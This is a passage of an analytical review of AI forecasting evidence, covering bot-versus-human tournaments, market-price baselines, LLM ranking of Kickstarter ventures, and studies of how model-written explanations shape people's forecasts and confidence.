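Metaculus runs its own bots (automated forecasters) with nearly the same simple prompt every season, which allows a rough comparison. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate pipelines beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead corresponds to six to twelve months of progress in the underlying models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good pipeline is worth around nine months.

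That figure is probably somewhat too high, because these five bots were picked for having the best results, which partly reflect luck. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts the general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

The choice of model used to matter much more than the pipeline. A simple Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and one running o3 came second in the next. In spring 2026, no Metaculus bot reached the top ten. By then nearly all serious competitors had a leading model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the pipeline makes a much larger difference when that is the case. Most of the improvement since 2024 therefore seems to come from better models, while the pipeline helps determine who wins each season. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a forecast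 gets the model without the full pipeline, so the forecast may be less accurate than one from the top system on the leaderboard.

### Human forecasts frozen in 2024

Within weeks of the institute's announcement, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems improve every month, while the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time. A new human round would fix this, unless the superforecasters also used AI, since the round would then no longer compare humans with machines.

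Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its teams discuss each question and revise their answers as news comes in. This is only partly right, because halfway through the nine-day exercise Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts and reasons. But each question had only about eight forecasts on average, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 people. Its best forecasts may well be more accurate than those in the benchmark.

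A reader who commented on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite objection, that comparing one model's forecast with the superforecasters' median is unfair to the model. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than any one member's. The objection applies less to Cassi and xAI, whose entries also combine several forecasts.

The two sides also disagree about which questions matter. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment points out that some of them can be answered largely from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about less predictable situations with little data, and the company says it hasn't found that models match superforecasters on those questions, although it admits the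 sample is small.

### Starting from a market price

When an entrant is given the market price, a good score may show only that markets forecast well. In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that an entrant who copied the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions in August 2026. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

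ForecastBench's organisers also run their own models with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by copying the price. These models can't search for news, and many are old, so the figures understate what a leading system can do. But they are a reason to be cautious about models' forecasts on questions that no market covers, such as whether a planned product will sell.

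Dominus then tested each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The test is slightly harsher than Dominus's summary implies because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. Across 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084.

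With so many entries, a few will look good by luck. Dominus found that 437 entries were clearly worse than the market before any correction, leaving 90 that might be about equal to it. If all 90 were exactly equal, about two would still appear significantly better by chance. The two that did were Cassi's system, which beat the market by 0.022, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve more credit than a lucky pair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for ranking high on much the same data. Their scores differ by only about 0.005, and the superforecasters' score depends on 57 questions, so Cassi's lead on market questions could easily be chance.

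Using the market price is defensible, because a forecaster who wants the best probability should use all the information available. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The important test is then whether the forecaster adds anything to the price. Even a forecaster less accurate than the market can do so if their errors are different, because combining the two forecasts can reduce the error. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.13, and a model gave them 40% and 90%, for a worse score of 0.185. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65% and 70%, which scores 0.106, better than either.

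The evidence that models add information beyond market prices is mixed. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that the system in *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's analysis of 25 ForecastBench rounds, found that leading models added almost nothing to the price and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added far more, but in only one round. The two results may differ because *AIA Forecaster* tested a full pipeline with extensive search.

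Good Judgment summarises a smaller *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and in its reasons for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters beat the market, although each success of this kind improves their relative score only slightly. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% probability, when the market probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, and at 92% the market's Brier score would have been only 0.006 worse than theirs.

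A more recent success for superforecasters should also be read with caution. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won in Alaska. Iowa accounts for more than a third of the difference. Superforecasters gave the Democrat who won there a 52% chance, and the market gave him 43%. Superforecasters were also more confident than the market about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan, so a single judgment about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

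### Metaculus: the same questions at the same time

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having bots and professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions in the same season. The Pros have excellent records on the site, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and Metaculus compared the Pros' median or average forecast with that of ten top bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were selected.

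The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Ben Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* followed on 1 December:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
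|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes zero (p = 0.94) |

If the Pros gave 70% to something that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.3 means they gave it 69%. Within a year, the gap shrank from large to too small to measure with about a hundred questions. Metaculus's statement that Pros led by a large margin in every contest, which Good Judgment could still cite in July, came before the spring results.

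The best individual Pros remain ahead of the best individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Combining bots into teams also seems to improve their scores. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowers the score, though, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

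The spring bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus warns that these groups are too small for firm conclusions. All the questions resolved within a few months, so the tournaments can't show who is better at forecasting several years ahead.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer competition, and he now considers them close to human performance. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

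Ordinary forecasting questions may also be easier for models than the questions people ask when they want advice. A manager usually wants to know what will happen if the firm does something, such as cutting its prices. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

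A model that matches superforecasters can still be inaccurate on questions where superforecasters do badly. Alexander's example is AI progress, which both top humans and top AI systems have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but many misses in the same direction suggest a shared mistake.

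### Do the models people prefer also forecast better?

ForecastBench offers one of the few comparisons of more than a handful of models. Karger and colleagues compared Brier scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two anonymous models' answers they prefer. The correlation was −0.68, so better-liked models tended to have lower (better) Brier scores. The formula used earlier for rationales implies that the better-liked of two models would be the better forecaster about 74% of the time.

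This supports the idea that a model which writes appealing answers is likely to forecast well, but the evidence is limited. With only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9 in size. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost any measure of quality would separate those two. Arena users judge answers to all sorts of requests, including code and poems, so their ratings measure explanatory fluency only roughly.

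General capability could produce the whole correlation, as in any comparison between models, by making a model's answers more appealing and its forecasts more accurate. If general capability had a correlation of 0.82 with both popularity and forecasting accuracy, and nothing else connected popularity to accuracy, their correlation would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, almost exactly what Karger and colleagues found. They also found a correlation of −0.67 between Brier scores and the logarithm of training compute, which fits this explanation but was only marginally significant.

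To separate the explanations, a researcher would need models of similar capability that differ in how much people like their answers. Developers could create such a pair by training two copies of one model, one to write more persuasively. If that copy became more popular but no better at forecasting, the correlation across models would be no reason to trust persuasive writing.

Other comparisons also suggest that forecasting ability goes with general capability, or at least with reasoning. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning, were better at ranking new ventures. Yang and colleagues' grades for reasoning have five parts. The grade for how well a model combined its evidence into an argument has a rank correlation of 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, compared with 0.6 for the grade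 for its choice of sources. With only five models, one of the five grades could easily stand out by chance.

The relationship is much less useful for choosing between models that are all good. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt. These were some of the leaders:

| Model | Average score against the other bots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
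| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.9 | 2.8 to 11.0 |

GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-5.1, and o3 did about as well as models released months later. The intervals overlap so much that the true order could be quite different. The prompt required every bot to consider the time left, the status quo, and one scenario for each answer, so readers couldn't tell the models apart by checking their rationales for these features.

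### When stronger models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that stronger models gave worse forecasts than weaker ones for series that grow fast and can suddenly change direction.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. A new app has 1,000 users in its first month, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. A weak model misses the pattern and repeats the last figure, 8,000. A stronger model forecasts 16,000 and explains the doubling well: each user brings in another. If the doubling continues, the stronger model is right. But if the novelty wears off and the number falls to 4,000, the stronger model is off by 12,000 users and the weak model by 4,000. The stronger model explained the past growth correctly, but its forecast is worse because it assumes that each user will keep bringing in another.

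Such reversals may not show up in an average over hundreds of questions, most of which concern slower changes. They matter more to people who ask about young companies, epidemics or speculative markets. On these questions, a model's rank on a general leaderboard and its skill at explaining the growth so far may both be poor guides to its accuracy.

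## Predicting which ventures will raise money

Forecasters have little past data on young companies, and much of the available evidence is the founders' own case for why they will succeed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde had models and people rank thirty such ventures before anyone knew how they would do. All were US technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products still in development. Each project launched after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could recall the result.

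### Thirty projects, 870 comparisons

GPT-5 summarized each campaign page in about 500 words, covering the problem, the product, the team and the risks. The summaries left out names, prices, pledges so far and backers' comments. Nineteen models then compared each of the 30 projects with every other one in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words and then named the project it predicted would raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

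346 managers did the same task, each judging three pairs, and the researchers pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students, ranked printed summaries on camera so they couldn't consult a model. Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers posted the predictions in a public archive before they knew the outcomes. The campaigns closed during November.

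| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(The paper's introduction and Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament* credit the best investor with about three pairs in five. The results section has 67%, which fits a rank correlation of 0.45 better.)

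With only thirty projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be chance, and both the managers and the weakest investor fell below that. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). That second comparison is also between the best of 19 models and the best of three investors, and a larger group has more chances to produce a high score by luck. The 19 models averaged 0.51, only a little above the best investor.

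The managers had some handicaps. Each saw at most six projects. The models were told they were expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' survey introduced the projects as start-up ventures. The managers could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which the survey described as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd". This may have led some of them to choose what they thought others would choose.

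### How the managers found the money

The last column of the table shows value capture, which is the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects divided by the money raised by the five that actually did best. The managers did well on this measure because so few projects raised most of the money. Projects raised from $10 to $481,926, and two of them, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, accounted for 78% of the money raised by the actual top five. A forecaster who picked both scored at least 78%, while one who missed either could score no more than 66%. As a result, twelve forecasters scored above 83% and the rest scored about 50% or less.

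Rank correlation, by contrast, depends on the positions of all 30 projects. A forecaster who put the ring and the vacuum cleaner first and second and shuffled the other 28 at random would average a rank correlation of 0.19, the same as the managers', but a value capture of 82%. So the managers seem to have identified the two big successes and ranked the rest little better than chance. The best investor ranked the whole list more accurately but had only one of the two in the top five.

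Someone with money to invest may care more about value capture, but value capture here depends almost entirely on two projects. A randomly chosen top five would include both only about 2% of the time, so the managers probably recognized their promise. But if two other projects had been the big successes, the investor might have come out ahead.

### A rule that fits on one line

The published list contains 13 physical products and 17 apps, websites or other software projects. A simple rule that ranks every physical product above every software project correctly orders 192 of the 221 pairs that contain one of each. If the rule treats projects within each group as tied, its rank correlation with the money raised is 0.63, which is higher than that of any human forecaster or the average model.

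I chose this rule after seeing the outcomes of these thirty projects, so its accuracy on them benefits from hindsight. But it also works on a second sample of 26 projects that the researchers used to check their results. It gets 140 of that sample's 168 mixed pairs right, for a rank correlation of 0.58. On the same sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.69.

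The best models therefore seem to use information beyond this one cue, but less than a correlation of 0.74 suggests. As in Dawes's studies of student admissions, the right comparison for a sophisticated judge is a crude rule. A model may write 300 words on market size and competition and still get most of its accuracy from the fact that gadgets raise more than apps. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde could test this by scoring the models only on pairs of ventures of the same type, for which the rule gives no prediction.

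### Few projects and quick results

Models generally did worse on the second sample, which had no human forecasters. GPT-5 mini dropped from 0.71 to 0.49, and the model rankings on the two samples correlated at only 0.54. Part of the drop came from the second sample being harder, since 15% of its pairs differed by $100 or less, compared with 5% in the first. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both samples, but one tournament of this size can't show which of several good models to use.

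Repeating the forecasts didn't help much. The researchers ran four models ten times each on the second sample and added up the wins. Three improved slightly and one got clearly worse, so the average change was about zero. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.9, ten runs are equivalent to 1.1. A single run also already put each project through 50 comparisons, which would have cancelled much of the random variation. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone.

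A Kickstarter total is known within weeks and measures how many people want an offer and how much they will pay. It doesn't show whether the company will deliver the product, make a profit or survive. Nobody reacts to the Kickstarter forecast, whereas a manager's forecast about entering a market has to account for rivals who may cut their prices in response. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* acknowledges these limits, and its results apply best to a first sorting of proposals in the same format.

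### Which test scores go with foresight?

The researchers also compared the 19 models' rank correlations in the tournament with their scores on three standard tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert reasoning), MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge), and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Test | Change in rank correlation per standard deviation, test on its own | Share of variation explained | Change with all three tests together |
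|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.084 | 32% | +0.154 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.029 | 4% | −0.037 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.045 | 9% | −0.051 |

Of the tests, only Humanity's Last Exam had a statistically significant relation to foresight. The researchers conclude that strategic prediction depends more on connecting ideas across fields than on knowing facts. But Csaszar also told Michigan Ross that prediction "requires a broad set of knowledge", although the test of broad knowledge had no clear relation to foresight.

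Nineteen models are too few to separate these explanations. The 95% interval for MMLU-Pro runs from about −0.05 to +0.10, so its true relation to foresight could be as strong as the one estimated for Humanity's Last Exam. Twelve of the 19 models also scored between 83% and 88% on MMLU-Pro, which leaves little variation to compare with foresight, while the same twelve ranged from about 11% to 27% on Humanity's Last Exam. The models are also not independent cases, because five are versions of GPT-5, and three of those are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

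GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did so well on Kickstarter projects, fell below the average of 249 MBA students in a business simulation. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had models run a battery company for eight simulated years and divide its research budget between an established technology and a new one. They renamed the company and its products so that models wouldn't recognise a well-known teaching exercise. OpenAI's small o3-mini did best, and several models from early 2025 also beat the students' average.

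Models with higher scores for scientific reasoning and better ratings from chat users also did better in the simulation up to a point, but among the newest models the relation levelled off or reversed. Chat ratings are the closest of these measures to explanatory fluency, so this is evidence against choosing a strategic adviser by how good its answers sound. GPT-5 gave a sensible-sounding reason for cutting research on the new technology, "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements", and then missed the growth that followed.

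The simulation scores decisions rather than forecasts, and its rules reward investing in the new technology. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to profit, revenue and final sales of the new product. GPT-5 did well on profit, so giving profit more weight could have raised its score. Both studies predate the models now in use.

### Did the written analyses matter?

Every model in the Kickstarter tournament wrote an analysis before choosing, so the results can't show whether writing it improved the choice. Researchers could test this by running the same model on the same pairs and asking only for the winner. In a third version, the model could write 300 words about something else first, which would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of extra computation. They would need to switch off any hidden reasoning, or the model could still work through the argument before answering.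 In the tournament, hidden reasoning helped one Grok model a great deal, but DeepSeek's ordinary chat version had a higher rank correlation than its reasoning version.

Nobody rated the analyses, so we don't know whether a model's better analyses went with its better choices. Comparing ratings for right and wrong choices would be misleading, because a pair with one obviously stronger project is easy both to explain and to get right. The tournament allows a fairer comparison because each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. When a model's choice changed, it wrote one analysis for the right project and one for the wrong project, based on the same two summaries. Readers who don't know the outcome could judge which analysis is better. If quality is a guide to accuracy, they should prefer the one for the right project more than half the time.

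If a model changed its answer on one pair in five, it would produce 87 such cases. That is too few to detect advantages as small as those found for human rationales, where the better-rated of two forecasts was more accurate 52% to 57% of the time. Nineteen models would produce about 1,650 cases, but all the cases would involve the same thirty projects.

Without such a test, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* goes too far in arguing that written analyses make a model's forecasts easier to audit than an executive's gut feeling because colleagues can inspect the logic and dispute it. The tournament gives no evidence that reading the analyses would help colleagues find the wrong forecasts.

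### Agreement with investors is not accuracy

Earlier studies measured how far models agree with investors, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score 138 business plans from a start-up competition on the same form as the judges. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average. Individual judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.25, but each plan had about four judges, and averaging removes some of their inconsistency. The averages of two separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.57, so GPT-3.5 agreed with the panel almost as well as a second panel would have.

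This doesn't show whether the model or the judges could pick successful companies. Suppose the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.45 with later success, like the best investor's ranking in the Kickstarter tournament. If *a* is the model's correlation with the judges and *b* is the judges' correlation with success, the model's own correlation with success must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

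With *a* = 0.52 and *b* = 0.45, the model's correlation with the outcome could be anywhere from −0.53 to almost 1, so the model could be far better than the judges or worse than guessing. The model and the judges may agree because both recognise a good business, or because both like a well-written plan, as writing was one of the ten items on the form.

Another experiment in the same study shows that a model can write business plans that appeal to investors. Csaszar and colleagues took ten plans from applicants to a start-up programme, gave GPT-3.5 only the section describing the problem, and had it write the rest. They corrected the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions to make the comparison fairer. The 250 evaluators, all with investing experience, rated GPT-3.5's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' and were five percentage points more likely to recommend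 them. Nobody founded the companies in GPT-3.5's plans, so there are no outcomes to compare with the ratings.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) also used agreement with experts as its standard, in two studies of 60 business models each. Single judgments were often inconsistent. When two business models were shown in both orders, the best combination of model and prompt picked the same winner 80.9% of the time and the worst only 29.9%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. Random choice would give 50%, so the worst combination's choices depended largely on position.

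When Doshi and colleagues pooled judgments across models, prompts and assumed roles, the correlation with the experts' judgments rose to about 0.67. But pooling can't correct a mistake the models and the experts share. In the Kickstarter tournament, a model that agreed perfectly with the weakest investor would have done little better than chance.

### Start-ups with known outcomes

Some newer studies do compare models' choices with what happened to real companies. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models anonymous profiles of founders and asked which would succeed. The founders DeepSeek-V3 chose succeeded more than six times as often as the baseline, compared with 2.9 times for those chosen by leading venture capital firms. But the outcomes had already happened when the models were tested, and a model may still recognise a famous founder's career without the name.

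How often a model's choices are right also depends on the share of winners in the test. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) reports that 9% of the 4,500 public profiles in this collection are successes, while Chen, Ternasky and colleagues put the rate for the market at 1.9%. A model whose choices are right 54% of the time when 9% of founders succeed would be right only 19% of the time in a pool with 1.9% winners, even if it were equally good at telling winners from losers.

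*PHBench* (2026) uses an even rarer outcome. Three Gemini models receive eleven anonymised facts about a product's launch on the website Product Hunt. They then estimate the chance that the product's maker will raise a Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. The prompt includes the base rate of 0.78%. *YC Bench* (2026) is a live benchmark that follows companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator, so it can avoid the problem of models recalling outcomes altogether.

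Funding is an awkward measure of success, however, because investors decide who gets it. A model that predicts funding well may have learned what investors like, which brings back the problem of agreement. Funding also helps companies succeed. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues gave this as their reason for not measuring success when they had a model sort 61,814 ventures for a German investment firm. They reported that the model worked 537 times faster than a human analyst and sorted the ventures into groups about as distinct as the analyst's, but neither result shows that it found better companies.

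## What people do with a model's explanation when they forecast

The models in the Kickstarter tournament chose alone, but more often a person asks a model about a decision, reads the answer and then makes their own forecast. The explanation might give the person a fact they lacked or help them notice that the model is wrong, but it might also make them surer of a bad forecast. To find out what effect it has, researchers compare people who get a model's help with similar people who get different help, or the same help without the explanation.

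### Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Everyone saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards everyone forecast again.

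*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) compares executives who consulted ChatGPT with executives who talked to colleagues, after both groups had made similar price forecasts. The ChatGPT group then raised its forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's turned out to be more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to name an exact price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to do so.

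With random assignment and so many people, it's fairly safe to conclude that ChatGPT raised the forecasts. The evidence about accuracy is much weaker, because everyone forecast the same price. Suppose both groups' first forecasts averaged $130. The second forecasts would then average $135.11 with ChatGPT and $127.80 after discussion. The ChatGPT group's average would be closer if the share ended the month above about $131.50, and the discussion group's if it ended below. One share's movement over one month therefore determined which group was more accurate, and that would still have been true with 3,000 executives.

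The optimism may not be limited to the executives' experiment. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecasting short-term returns expect trends to continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. ChatGPT had no live market data in the executives' experiment, so it may have assumed that Nvidia's long rise would continue.

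Parra-Moyano and colleagues also suggest that the executives gave too much weight to ChatGPT's answers because they were detailed and confident. If so, explanatory fluency would be part of the harm, but the experiment didn't test this. It could have done so by showing a third group ChatGPT's price forecast without its reasons. The measure of overconfidence is also doubtful, because someone who copies $142.50 from a chatbot may be no surer than someone who writes $140. Asking for a range that should contain the price 80% of the time would have measured confidence more directly.

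### More reasons, but not clearly better choices

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) examines more closely how a model affects people's thinking. In the study, 348 people with experience of business strategy predicted which of two Kickstarter projects would be more successful. Vitaloop, a water bottle with a filter, met its funding target, delivered on time and went on sale elsewhere. Tidee, a charging and storage product for power sockets, did none of these things.

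Participants watched pitch videos for two projects, listed each project's pros and cons, and then chose between them. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot with transcripts of the videos, and some had only three minutes per project. Kanis and colleagues sorted the pros and cons into ten categories per project, such as costs, market size and value to the customer, so a participant could cover up to 20 across both.

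| | No chatbot, no time limit | Chatbot, no time limit | No chatbot, three minutes | Chatbot, three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered (of 20) | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Points about costs, rivals, operations and similar matters | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Feeling of information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Feeling that the judgment was their own | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
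| Chose the right project | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot changed every measure in the table except the one in the last row, where neither difference was statistically significant. People with the chatbot considered a wider range of matters in less detail and remembered fewer of their own points. The number of categories people covered had almost no correlation with choosing the right project (0.07).

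The chatbot may still have helped. Across both time conditions, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +18 percentage points, so a substantial benefit is possible. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the test with a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot significantly improved choices under time pressure. But they had excluded 37% of the people who had both the chatbot and the time limit, and including everyone lowers that group's success rate from 65% to 61%. As with Nvidia, each result depends on a single outcome, in this case which of two projects succeeded.

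The chatbot's instructions may explain why so many extra points helped so little. Whenever someone asked for pros and cons, it had to give ten of each and weight each point from 0 to 7. In one answer about Tidee printed in the study, the weights of the pros add up to 57 and those of the cons to 56, so the reader got twenty sensible considerations but no hint that the project would fail. The chatbot also had instructions about only one project at a time, so it wasn't set up to say which of the two looked stronger, as the models in the Kickstarter tournament had to do.

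### Placebo explanations

Readers may also grow more confident just because a forecast comes with an explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use near Paris. A statistical model made the forecasts, and a standard method called SHAP divided each one into contributions from the inputs, such as the kilowatt-hours added because last week's use was high. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these figures into short written explanations. In an earlier study by the same team, the two models' explanations had averaged 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

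This experiment again used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers, in place of people without technical training. All 2,730 judgments therefore come from language models and are only indirect evidence about human readers.

In one task, readers judged which of four bands a forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% of the time with the explanation added. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in this or any other task, including predicting how a forecast would change if its inputs changed. But the error task may have been too hard to show a benefit. For 29 of the 60 forecasts, the error fell into the second band, so always choosing that band would have been right 48% of the time.

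The placebo test used the same task. A placebo explanation gives no information about what it is supposed to explain. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues of empty justifications, such as asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Lukassen and colleagues made their placebos by shuffling the real explanations, so each placebo was as fluent and detailed as a real explanation but described a different week from the forecast beside it. If a placebo raises confidence as much as the real explanation does, the reader is responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

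| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy was about the same whether forecasters saw a real explanation, a placebo or none. Real explanations raised confidence (p = 0.002), and placebos seemed to as well (p = 0.051). The difference between the two could be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text drives the increase in confidence. The results fit that conclusion, but the increase is only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

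Their clearest result is that explanations made readers less likely to spot misleading forecasts. The researchers produced such forecasts by replacing recent electricity use with abnormal figures, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm ones. Readers identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. On normal data, explanations slightly raised the share of forecasts that readers correctly called reliable, from 95% to 98%, so they made readers more trusting in both cases. The explanations correctly described how the abnormal figures had led to the forecast, but generally treated those figures as sensible.

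### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the facts of each case and GPT-4o's prediction, then gave their own answer. The participants didn't know the correct answers, though they weren't forecasting future events.

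One group in each half saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in one of three styles. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write neutral explanations, persuasive ones, and propaganda with logical fallacies. One of the propaganda explanations described a married executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

None of the styles had a significant effect on how often people were right. But people followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when they saw it alone. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. With propaganda, people took much longer to answer, and agreement declined, perhaps because readers found the exaggeration unconvincing.

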